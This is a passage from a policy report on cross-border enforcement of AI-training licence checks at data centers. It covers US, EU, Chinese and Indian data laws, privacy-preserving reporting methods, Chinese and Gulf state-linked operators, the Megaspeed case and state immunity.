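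The Act also covers "remote computing services", which provide computer storage or processing to the public. Renting out AI chips appears to fit this definition. A developer that trained models in its own data center and sold no computing to others would probably fall outside it.

### Who controls a record

The Act does not define control, so Hemmings and colleagues looked at how courts had read the same phrase in the rules on evidence. They rate each case by how much legal right the company has to the records and how much day-to-day ability it has to get them. Complete control of either kind is usually enough. Courts are also somewhat more demanding of a company that is a party to the case than of one that only holds records about others, as a data center would.

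A US company almost certainly controls the records of its overseas branch. It can also control a subsidiary's records if it owns a large enough share, so the American parent in the running example would probably have to produce the Malaysian subsidiary's customer files. If the parent managed all customer accounts from Seattle, it would already have many of those files. An American partner with half the shares in a joint venture and no access to its accounts would have a much better argument for refusing.

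Records held by a foreign parent are harder to obtain through its American subsidiary. Some courts require the subsidiary to have a legal right to the documents, while others accept a practical ability to obtain them. The Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) describes the practical test as settled, which understates the disagreement Hemmings and colleagues found.

A court also needs jurisdiction over the company. The U.S. Department of Justice says the CLOUD Act did not extend jurisdiction to any new companies, but the Balsillie Papers report argues that the existing limits are weak, because courts can combine a foreign company's American customers, advertising, dollar payments and contracts under US law to establish jurisdiction. A Malaysian-owned operator that rented chips to several developers in California might therefore have to answer a US order, while a competitor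 with only Asian customers would be less likely to.

### Contesting an order

A company can ask an American court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act created a special procedure for cases where the foreign country has an executive agreement with the United States, but that procedure covers only the contents of communications. It would not help an operator protect billing records or the results of a licence check. The operator could still argue comity, as the Bank of Nova Scotia did without success.

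Executive agreements let each country's investigators send orders directly to companies in the other. They remove legal barriers to compliance, such as privacy laws, but do not oblige a company to comply. Two were in force in July 2026, with Britain and Australia, according to Chavez. Canada was negotiating a third.

The U.S. Department of Justice says that an agreement does not by itself give either country jurisdiction over a company. The Balsillie Papers report argues that a country that signs an agreement consents to American orders on its territory and gives up part of its objection under international law. Both can be right, because a company may still be able to challenge jurisdiction in court after its government has lost much of its basis for a diplomatic protest.

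### Why the CLOUD Act is not an inspection law

The CLOUD Act is for criminal investigations. It does not authorize officials to enter a data center, count chips or demand a monthly report on every large customer. Investigators need a warrant to obtain the contents of an email account, and a judge must first find probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a particular crime. They can get basic records, such as a customer's name, payment details and login times, with a subpoena, but the subpoena must also concern an investigation.

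The executive agreements are similarly narrow. Orders under them must target specific people or accounts in a case of serious crime, and the Act forbids bulk collection. Routine reports would mostly concern developers who are not suspected of any crime.

If Congress made it a crime to train a large model without a licence, prosecutors could use the Act to obtain records about a particular suspect. To find suspects, the United States would need another law requiring parent companies to collect reports from their subsidiaries. An international agency would have no subpoena power unless its member states granted it.

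Where the Act does apply, technical protections would do little to hide the records of a licence check. A customer can stop a cloud company from reading its model by holding its own encryption keys, but Chavez notes that encryption generally does not protect metadata, such as who used the service and when. A licence check records mostly metadata. A sovereign cloud would keep that metadata from an American parent company only if the parent could not obtain the local operator's logs.

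### Laws that restrict sending records abroad

European and Chinese law restrict what companies may give to foreign authorities, and India has a stricter rule for payment data:

| Law | What it restricts | Who can authorize a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Obeying a foreign court's or agency's order for personal data without an international agreement | The EU or a member state, by agreement; the company itself, if another legal ground applies |
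| Article 32 of the EU Data Act | Giving foreign governments non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law | The EU or a member state, by agreement; otherwise the company, if the foreign legal system has certain safeguards |
| Article 36 of China's Data Security Law | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies | The "competent authorities" of the Chinese government |
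| The Reserve Bank of India's 2018 directive on payment data | Storing data about payments within India anywhere else | The Reserve Bank, if a foreign regulator needs the data |

The GDPR protects data about people, not companies. An operator in Germany could therefore tell a foreign regulator that a company with a certain licence number had used 40,000 chips without triggering Article 48. It would have to be more careful with the names of the company's owners or the engineers who logged in, because these are personal data.

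Article 48 leaves open other grounds for a transfer, and the European Commission described two of them to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case. A company may send personal data for an important public interest that EU or national law recognizes. It may also send data for its own compelling legitimate interests, but only if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people. A monthly report would be repetitive, so the second ground would not cover it. An EU law on AI licences could establish the public interest needed for the first, and would be a much safer basis than each operator's own judgment. A company whose transfers violate these rules can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

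The same chapter of the GDPR restricts transfers to international organizations, so an AI agency with its own database would also need a legal route for receiving personal data. The Commission can approve transfers to an organization whose data protection it finds adequate, and first did so in July 2025, for the European Patent Organisation.

The Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025, and covers much of what the GDPR leaves out. Cloud companies must take reasonable steps to stop foreign governments from unlawfully obtaining non-personal data. When no international agreement applies and obeying a foreign order would risk breaking EU or national law, a company may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific. A foreign court must also be able to review the company's objections and take account of the interests that European law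 protects.

Under the Data Act, an order is specific if, for example, it shows "a sufficient link to certain suspected persons or infringements". An American warrant could meet that standard, but a standing demand for every large customer's computing total probably could not. The operator can ask a national authority for an opinion, and may refuse to transfer the data if it gets no answer within a month. However, Article 32 forbids only transfers that conflict with another law. If the customer's contract allowed the operator to report the customer's usage, the operator would have a strong argument that doing so broke no trade-secret law.

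China's rule is simpler and stricter, because a company needs government approval to give a foreign law enforcement body even harmless data. Violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan and, in serious cases, the loss of a business licence. The law does not define a law enforcement body. BIS could well count as one, since it investigates and punishes violations of export rules, but a technical agency that only verified licences might not. Data sent to such an agency would still be subject to China's separate controls on exporting personal information and "important data", for which a company may need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have notified them or published a category that includes it.

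Article 36 applies according to where the data is stored, so it can affect a data center outside China. If an operator in Malaysia kept its only customer records in Hangzhou, Malaysian police would need Chinese approval to receive them.

### How localization can help the host state

India addressed this difficulty in April 2018, when its Reserve Bank told card networks and other payment companies to store their payment data only in India so that it would have "unfettered supervisory access". Companies may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within a day. In 2021 the Reserve Bank stopped American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new customers because they had not complied. It lifted the ban on Mastercard about a year later.

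The directive does not cover computing records, but payment companies, like data center operators, hold detailed records about customers whom a regulator wants to supervise. With a similar rule for licence checks, a host state could compare a data center's logs with its machines and question the staff who kept them, without having to ask a parent company in Seattle or Hangzhou for evidence.

The host state could get most of the benefit of localization by requiring a complete local copy of the records and allowing other copies abroad. Banning foreign copies adds little to an inspector's power and makes the records harder for other governments to obtain. Malaysia, the host state in the running example, has no general localization law, and its privacy law allows personal data to be sent to countries with similar protection and in some other cases. Malaysia could therefore require a local copy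 without stopping the American parent from keeping its own.

### Canada's order to OVHcloud

On April 19, 2024, a Canadian court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police information about customers linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted account details and connection data for a national security investigation, but not the contents of any messages. An operator would use similar records to identify a customer in a licence check, though the police asked about particular accounts in a criminal case.

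The order covered OVHcloud's French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, French officials warned in May 2024 and again in January 2025 that handing the data over directly would violate France's 1968 law on foreign requests for evidence. American courts have often set that law aside. France's justice ministry promised to process a treaty request quickly, and OVHcloud had already preserved the data, but the Canadian authorities still insisted on direct disclosure.

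In September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian privacy lawyer, sets out the reasoning. The subsidiary had earlier helped police obtain details about an address in Germany, which the judge took as evidence that it controlled such records. The parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because OVHcloud had data centers there and its website presented the group as one global business. The judge accepted that the French law applied but saw little risk of prosecution, and held that police did not have to use the treaty.

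The lawyer objects that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that asking the parent for a favor is different from having a right to its files. In the 2018 case the judge relied on most, the American company Craigslist had already agreed to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud refused. These are strong objections to the finding about the subsidiary. The argument for jurisdiction over the parent is better, because a company that earns money from data centers in Canada has more than a website there, although the subsidiary ran them.

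The ruling may also discourage cooperation. If helping the police once counts as proof that a subsidiary controls foreign records, its lawyers will advise it to refuse next time. Local staff who now informally pass on a regulator's questions might stop.

OVHcloud applied for judicial review in October 2025. In *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*, the French deputy Bastien Lachaud asked his government how it would protect the company. The government replied in March 2026 that the 1968 law applies to foreign requests for data on servers in France. Individuals who violate it face up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and companies face a fine of €90,000.

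Canadian authorities then charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice. OVHcloud (2026) announced the charges on July 31 and said it would contest them. No verdict was public by early December.

According to Geist (2026), a Canadian bill, C-22, would let courts authorize police to request customer and transmission data directly from foreign platforms. The bill may make such requests more common, and Geist expects it to weaken privacy safeguards.

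The direct route was also slow. The police still did not have the data when Canada brought the charges 27 months after the order, although OVHcloud says France had offered to handle a treaty request within weeks. Treaty requests often take many months, so they would usually be too slow for a regulator trying to stop a 90-day training run, too. A licence check would need a channel that both governments had approved before any records were requested.

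### Sending less information abroad

The operator could do the whole check in Malaysia and tell a foreign verifier only yes or no on whether every customer above the threshold had a valid licence. This would keep the customers' names and computing totals from the verifier, but it would also hide careless or dishonest checks. It could also miss a developer that split a training run among several countries, because each operator could truthfully answer yes.

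A licence check can leak information. If the operator looked up the Singapore company's licence number in a foreign database, whoever ran the database would learn that the company was about to start a large job in Malaysia. A similar problem arose when web browsers checked a website's security certificate with its issuer to see whether the certificate was still valid, because the issuer could see which sites people visited. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, ended that service in 2025 partly for this reason and publishes lists of canceled certificates instead. A licensing agency could likewise publish a signed list of valid licences for operators to download and search locally.

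Operators could also report to the host state's regulator, which would then pass on what an agreement requires. Tax authorities already share bank account information in this way. A 2010 US law requires foreign banks to identify accounts held by Americans, which conflicted with privacy laws in many countries. The United States therefore made agreements under which banks report to their own country's tax authority, which forwards the information each year. The arrangement for computing would be similar, but reports would have to arrive much sooner than an annual exchange allows. The foreign verifier could receive full customer records, but would see only what the host state collected and chose to send.

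If a government will not let records leave the country, foreign officials may be able to read them under supervision. China had long kept American regulators from inspecting the files of Chinese companies' auditors. After Congress threatened to remove those companies from US stock exchanges, the two countries reached an agreement on inspections in August 2022. American inspectors examined complete audit files in Hong Kong that autumn. China agreed under heavy financial pressure, which a new AI agency might not be able to apply.

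Operators could also send totals instead of customer records. An operator might report that a site had supplied 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a quarter and refused two customers. A verifier could compare the total with the site's chips and electricity use, and ask about any large gap. But the verifier could not tell from the total whether the site had run one large training run or 12 jobs of 10^25 operations each. If the site had only two big customers, either could also subtract its own use from the total to find the other's. Reporting the number of customers in several size ranges would help the verifier more, although a range with one customer in it could still identify that customer.

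### What cryptographic proofs can add

Cryptography could let operators add up a developer's computing across borders without showing each other their records. Suppose operators in Malaysia, Brazil and Japan had supplied the same developer with 4, 5 and 3 units of 10^25 operations. The Malaysian operator would split its 4 into three random numbers that add up to 4, such as 9, −7 and 2. It would keep one and send one to each of the others, who would do the same with their own figures. Each operator would then add up the three numbers it held and publish the result.

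The published results would add up to 12 units, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above a threshold of 10^26. Each operator would learn the combined total, but not how much either of the others had supplied. Real systems use much larger random numbers, and can reveal whether the total passed the threshold without revealing the total itself. The method also hides the individual amounts from the verifier, but it works only if the operators know they are dealing with the same developer, so a developer could defeat it by using three shell companies with no visible connection.

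A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The operator would first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from its log of jobs, so that any later change to the log could be detected. It would then prove that the agency had digitally signed a licence for every job in the log above 10^26 operations. The verifier could check the proof without learning any customer's name. A proof about a log of a few thousand jobs is far easier to produce than one about the training itself.

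The proof would not show that the log was complete, because an operator could leave out an unlicensed job and still produce a valid proof about the rest. Chips that signed their own usage records would make such omissions harder. Some of the hardware features this requires are also used in confidential computing, which Chavez considers an incomplete solution for large-scale training.

Random inspections are a simpler way to look for missing jobs. A cluster of 40,000 chips might consist of 5,000 servers with eight chips each. If the operator had left 250 of them, or 5 percent, out of its log, an inspector who checked 60 servers at random would miss all of the hidden ones with a probability of about

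0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The inspector would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A local inspector could compare the servers with the full customer records in Malaysia and send only the result abroad.

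## Chinese and other state-linked operators

A local inspector can check servers in a Chinese company's data center the same way as in an American company's. Governments outside the host state will find it harder to enforce the licence, because the United States cannot order a parent company in Hangzhou to change what its subsidiary does, and a government that owns an operator may not want to punish it.

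A state-linked operator is one that a government owns, controls or strongly directs. The Chinese state owns China Telecom. Alibaba and Tencent are private companies, but the government has a good deal of influence over them. In September 2025, for example, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

### Who controls the operator, the chips and the customer

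"Chinese data centers abroad" can mean several arrangements, and which states could enforce a licence check depends on the arrangement. The table places each arrangement in Malaysia and adds a state-owned operator from a third country.

| Arrangement | States with a usable means of control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese operator uses American chips | Malaysia, through its territory; China, through the parent; the United States, through the supply of new chips | The United States has little power over chips already installed |
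| A Chinese operator uses Chinese chips | Malaysia, through its territory; China, through the parent and the chips | If China does not cooperate, Malaysia has to enforce the check alone |
| A Chinese customer rents from a Malaysian or American operator | Malaysia, through its territory; the United States, through the chips and any American parent; China, through the customer's parent | The operator may not know who the customer is |
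| A Saudi state-owned operator uses American chips | Malaysia, through its territory; Saudi Arabia, as owner; the United States, through the supply of new chips | Saudi Arabia would be regulating its own company |

Malaysia has the most direct power in every case. American influence depends mainly on whether the operator wants more American chips. A Chinese company that built its data center with Huawei chips would have no commercial reason to comply with American demands, so the US would have almost no influence over it. China would then be the only government besides Malaysia's with much control.

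### The overseas capacity of Chinese companies

No public source gives the number of AI chips that Chinese companies operate abroad. The companies publish how many cloud regions and availability zones they have, where a zone is a separate site or group of sites within a region. In 2025 Alibaba Cloud had 91 zones in 29 regions, Tencent Cloud had about 55 in 21, and Huawei Cloud had more than 90 in more than 30. These totals include mainland China and don't distinguish zones that mostly host websites from zones full of AI chips.

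The companies' expansion plans show where they are going, but are a poor guide to their AI capacity. In September 2025 Alibaba announced its first data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in five other countries, including Malaysia. Tencent has promised to invest $500 million in Indonesia by 2030. If an installed H100 costs about $40,000, spending all of that on AI servers would buy 12,500 H100s, less than a third of the 40,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. There is little evidence of large Huawei AI clusters outside China. In 2025 Huawei reportedly offered small numbers of Ascend chips to customers in the Gulf and Thailand.

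Chinese companies may have more computing power abroad as customers than as operators. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent had access to most of the 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a Japanese company's data center in Osaka. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, the whole site would have 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold that section 744.24 now sets for renting to Chinese companies. A count of Chinese-run data centers would exclude this site because its operator is Japanese.

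### The headquarters test

American chip controls treat a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The test matters most when a Chinese company buys chips through a subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) sets out the test's history.

BIS introduced the licence requirement for such purchases on November 17, 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part that covered the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied.

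BIS took a year to answer. It said in the guidance that the older requirement had remained in force throughout because it predated the Diffusion Rule. An exporter that sold chips to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary in October 2025, for example, might object that BIS had not given fair warning. That objection is weaker for sales after January 15, 2026, when BIS published a rule stating that it would normally refuse licences for such sales.

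In the guidance, BIS reminded exporters to apply for licences and told them how to report past violations, but it let genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the regulations keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". This avoided shutting down working data centers but left Chinese operators with whatever computing power they had acquired during the year of uncertainty. Lawmakers writing an AI licence law would face a similar choice about clusters that predated it. They could let operators keep their chips and still require them to check customers from then on.

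### The 50 percent ownership test

In September 2025, BIS adopted a different test, the Affiliates Rule, for companies with owners on the Entity List. A company would automatically face the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held at least 50 percent of it. According to a notice in the Federal Register, indirect stakes and the combined stakes of several listed owners count toward that threshold. The restrictions would also pass down a chain of companies. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the rule would cover the third even though the listed company's share of it was only 25 percent.

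The two tests can give different results for the same Malaysian operator:

| Who owns the operator | Headquarters test | 50 percent test |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese cloud company that is not on the Entity List owns all of it | Covered | Not covered |
| A listed company based in Dubai, with no Chinese parent, owns 60 percent | Not covered | Covered |
| Two listed Chinese companies own 30 and 25 percent, and a Malaysian family owns the rest and runs the company | Probably not covered | Covered |
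| A listed Chinese company owns 45 percent and chooses the managers | Unclear | Not covered |
| A Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns all of it, with no company behind them | Probably not covered | Not covered unless the owner is listed |

*The table leaves out the separate US licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia.*

A percentage is easier to check than control, but companies can arrange their shares to stay below it. The headquarters test depends on the company at the top of the ownership chain rather than on individual shareholdings, but that company may be hard to identify if nobody holds a majority. The test also fits individuals badly, since a person has no headquarters. The ownership inquiries required by the November 2026 rule partly deal with these problems.

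The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force, because the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. China made a matching concession in November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its own suspension for two months to carry out an agreement from trade talks with the United States. The two governments are apparently using these controls as bargaining chips. That is a drawback for a licence check, because operators need a definition of a state-linked company that does not change with each round of talks.

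### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and came under investigation in two countries before the United States blacklisted it. Its case shows that a company's formal ownership can reveal little about who controls it. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its legal owner is another Singapore company, Swiftdata. AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed, once led by Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026) reports that an interior design firm had been working from Swiftdata's registered office address for four years.

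The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time and one of its key controllers. The research group C4ADS says Huang became the controlling shareholder in March 2023, according to The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says* (2026). The police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down this role. They issued a warning and barred Huang from returning to Singapore.

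In February 2026 the Singapore police decided that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed the offences they were investigating, which concerned false declarations about servers. Companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. They needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to. The Ministry of Home Affairs complains that Supermicro, the American supplier, cooperated only to a limited extent, even after Singapore had asked the US government for help several times. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people other than Huang, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

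The American authorities have not announced a finding of guilt either. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describes a Commerce investigation that began in 2024, a visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 and a later criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the same month as the visit. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and the six other firms, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the listing that any diversion took place.

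The more serious claims remain allegations. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report that BIS agents suspected Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China and that US officials believe Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. China called the spying claims smears, and Singapore did not investigate Huang for espionage. Megaspeed says that reports about its business lack verifiable evidence.

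Alibaba has also faced allegations over its links to Megaspeed. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim the equipment if the subsidiary failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge dates from June 2024 and was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba might have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips, but the records do not prove this. Apex is one of the seven companies on the November list, which Alibaba called "erroneous", according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026).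 Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any restricted chips.

Even if Alibaba financed the chips, that would not make Megaspeed a Chinese company under either American test, because both are based on ownership, not debt. Yet a lender that can take a borrower's servers has some influence over how the borrower uses them. A host state could address this by requiring operators to declare their large lenders and customers as well as their shareholders. False declarations would then be an offence under local law. That would suit Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but has charged four people and four companies since February 2025, including for fraud in buying servers.

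### Customer screening as a condition of sale to China

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began deciding case by case whether to allow sales of some advanced chips to data centers inside China, provided the buyers screen their customers. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the change to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, but the newer B200 does not.

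The exporter must certify that the buyer will do this screening, and the application must describe the procedures and the building's physical security. The application must also list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. A commercial cloud company in China could have to name almost every customer, and Chinese data law may require official approval before the company gives BIS such a list.

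Another condition protects American supply by capping total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the United States. Nvidia would have to ship a million H200s to American customers before it could send 500,000 to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of each shipment to confirm how powerful the chips are. The laboratory does not check whether the buyer screens its customers, the condition closest to a licence check.

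Officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security may verify the certifications by any method they consider appropriate, but they would need China's consent to visit a data center there. Under a 2004 arrangement, China's commerce ministry takes part in such visits. During a visit, officials could confirm that the chips were in the building, but to test the screening they would also need to compare the operator's customer list with its account and usage records.

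There is some evidence that exporters accepted the conditions, but no public evidence that Chinese data centers have kept them. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the United States had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. BIS would normally have refused an application without the certifications, so the approvals suggest that some exporters provided them. Nvidia also said that it had earned nothing from these chips yet and did not know whether China would let them in. Neither government has published any inspection results.

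The January rule also treated Chinese companies less favorably abroad than at home. Alibaba could get a case-by-case review of H200s for Hangzhou, but BIS would normally refuse the same chips for Alibaba's data center in Malaysia. BIS may have wanted to stop Chinese companies from expanding overseas, but foreign officials could verify customer screening much more easily in Malaysia than in China. If the aim were to enforce AI licences, that would be a reason to reverse the preference.

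### G42 and Humain

The United States has been more willing to supply state-linked operators in the Gulf. The chairman of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's national security adviser. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025 to build data centers and develop AI. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second per chip and 34 percent utilization, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in

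10^26 ÷ (35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.34) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or 39 days

The approvals required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions, but the governments have not published the full terms. More is known about G42's earlier commitments. American officials worried about its links with Chinese companies, so it agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 under an agreement on security standards that both governments helped to develop, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. G42 also created what it calls a regulated technology environment, with rules and technical controls on who can enter its sites and use its chips. Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

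G42 and Humain report on their own compliance with these conditions, and BIS can investigate. American partners can monitor the parts of the business they are involved in, and the UAE Embassy says these partners receive continuous information about G42's American chips. Microsoft has technical knowledge that BIS may lack, but it makes money from the partnership. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025, so it would depend heavily on the companies' reports.

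BIS can still put pressure on both companies by controlling future supplies. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements on advanced chips for several country groups, including Country Group D:4, which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS could therefore refuse further shipments to an operator that broke its promises about a previous one.

These arrangements are the closest precedent for getting a state-linked operator to accept ongoing foreign conditions. But they aim to keep chips and computing power away from China, and the United States has not required either company to refuse every developer without an AI licence. An operator would find that requirement harder to accept if the unlicensed developer were its own government. Foreign monitoring would be most useful in that case, but the government would also have the strongest reason to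 resist it.

### State immunity

An operator owned by a foreign government may be able to claim state immunity, a defense that private companies lack. State immunity stops one state's courts from judging another state, and separately protects the foreign state's property from seizure. Most countries make an exception for commercial activity. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, judges decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, regardless of its purpose. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds to stabilize its currency, because private companies issue bonds too.

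By the same reasoning, a state-owned operator acts commercially when it rents chips to a developer, even if the government's purpose is to gain influence. A foreign army training a model on its own cluster would have a better claim to immunity, since it might not be doing business with anyone. Malaysian courts have recognized a commercial exception to state immunity since 1990. China has had one since January 2024, after long giving foreign states complete immunity in its courts. This makes it harder for Beijing to object when other countries apply such an exception to Chinese companies.

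Many state-linked operators could not claim immunity under the American statute. The statute does not treat a company as part of a foreign state if the company was formed under a third country's law, so a Malaysian subsidiary of China Telecom would not qualify, although its parent might. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that a company qualifies through ownership only if the state directly owns a majority of its shares, so shares held through another company do not count.

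The prosecution of Halkbank, a majority state-owned Turkish bank, tested whether a state-owned company is immune from criminal charges. US prosecutors charged the bank in 2019 with helping Iran move about $20 billion in restricted funds. In April 2023 the Supreme Court held that the 1976 Act does not apply to criminal cases and so did not protect the bank. It told the appeals court to consider whether older, judge-made law did. The appeals court decided in October 2024 that this law gave a state-owned company no immunity for commercial conduct, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's appeal. The two sides discussed a settlement, and no jury has decided whether the bank was guilty.

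After *Halkbank*, a state-owned operator is unlikely to escape an American prosecution simply because a state owns it. But the charges against the bank involved payments through the American financial system, and prosecutors would still need a comparable connection between the United States and the data center to charge a Chinese operator for serving an unlicensed developer in Malaysia.

BIS could still block chip exports to an operator with immunity, because that requires no court judgment. Immunity could matter more to a host state that wanted to seize equipment. Malaysia could probably take servers that a foreign state-owned company rented to the public, but not servers that a foreign government used only for official work. An operator that ran both kinds of work on one cluster could argue that the whole cluster was immune. The host state could avoid this dispute by requiring the operator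 to waive immunity before opening the data center.

### The dispute over discrimination

The strongest reason for treating state-linked operators differently is the conflict of interest. A private company that ignores a licence check risks punishment by its government, but not if the government itself asked it to ignore the check. The government might also use the check to collect information about other developers. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a Chinese cloud company would find it difficult to resist a demand for such support in court. This concern applies to private companies as well as state-owned ones.

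American officials also make a narrower argument about evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the November rule on renting chips "a logical extension of existing controls" on buying them.

China's government says these rules interfere with ordinary trade. Global Times quotes the commerce ministry's complaint that the United States had disrupted cooperation between Chinese companies and "those of other countries", and Xinhua reports a similar objection from the foreign ministry about scientific cooperation. The ministries also accuse Washington of defining national security too broadly. Their complaint has some merit when the rule stops a Malaysian company from serving a Chinese online retailer that has no connection with weapons or spying.

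The treatment of the Gulf operators gives China another argument. If the problem were government control, G42 should face more suspicion than Alibaba, a private company, but the United States has sold G42 tens of thousands of chips. American officials would answer that the UAE accepted security conditions and is not a military rival. That reason is coherent, but it is about political alignment, not state ownership. China can also point out that the US government gives orders to American cloud and AI companies, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

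China filed a complaint against American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. WTO members must generally treat one another's trade equally, with an exception for essential security interests. The United States says each country decides for itself when this exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed and reviewed such claims, but the organization's appeals body has had no judges since 2020, so a losing government can block a final ruling by appealing. The complaint is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute.

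A licence check could avoid much of this dispute by applying the same standard to every operator and adding outside inspection wherever a government is the owner, lender or main customer. That would cover a Chinese state company in Malaysia, Humain in Riyadh and a private American operator with a large military contract. It would still affect some countries more than others, but operators could do something to satisfy it, which they can't do about a rule based on nationality. Alibaba, for example, could let an independent inspector compare its customer records with its machines.

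### What China could require of its operators abroad

China has enough legal power to impose a licence check on many of its companies' overseas data centers. Like the United States, it could order the parent company to carry out the check. It could also use its powers as owner to replace the managers of companies that belong to the central government. Chinese companies generally have to register large foreign investments with the authorities or get approval for them, so before a company built a new overseas data center, the government could require it to promise to check AI licences there.

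China could also use its Export Control Law of 2020, which covers services as well as goods and technology and applies when a Chinese citizen or company supplies a controlled item to a foreigner. It could add large-scale AI computing to the list of controlled services and require a licence to provide it. If Alibaba's head office managed the customer accounts of its Malaysian subsidiary, the Chinese government could argue that the parent company was supplying the service. A subsidiary that ran its own accounts would have a better case that the law did not apply, since it is a Malaysian company.

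For a data center with Chinese chips, the Chinese government could attach conditions to the hardware. It would first have to put the chips under export control. The law allows it to do this temporarily, for up to two years at a time, even if the chips are not on the regular control list. Buyers of controlled goods must promise not to change the use or pass the goods to someone else without permission, and China could expand that promise to include a licence check. This would closely resemble the conditions that BIS can impose on American chips, and would also work on a Malaysian operator with no Chinese owner.

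China already uses the law against particular foreign buyers. In April 2025 it added 16 American organizations to its export control list and banned exports to them of goods with both civil and military uses. Xinhua reports that exporters must still apply for a licence for each sale while the ban is suspended. The ministry therefore has experience checking named customers, but it has not had to judge how a foreign customer uses a data center.

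China's AI rules would be less useful without new legislation. Its main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers of influential public services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules would not cover a model that a Singapore company trained in Malaysia and offered only to customers outside China, even if Alibaba owned the data center.

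An operator that turned away a customer to comply with an American rule could be punished under Decree 835, but a Chinese requirement to make the same check would remove that risk. Chinese officials might, however, enforce the requirement strictly against foreign developers and leniently against Chinese ones. The host state would be best placed to notice this if it kept its own copy of the customer records.

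## How a treaty could divide authority between headquarters and host states

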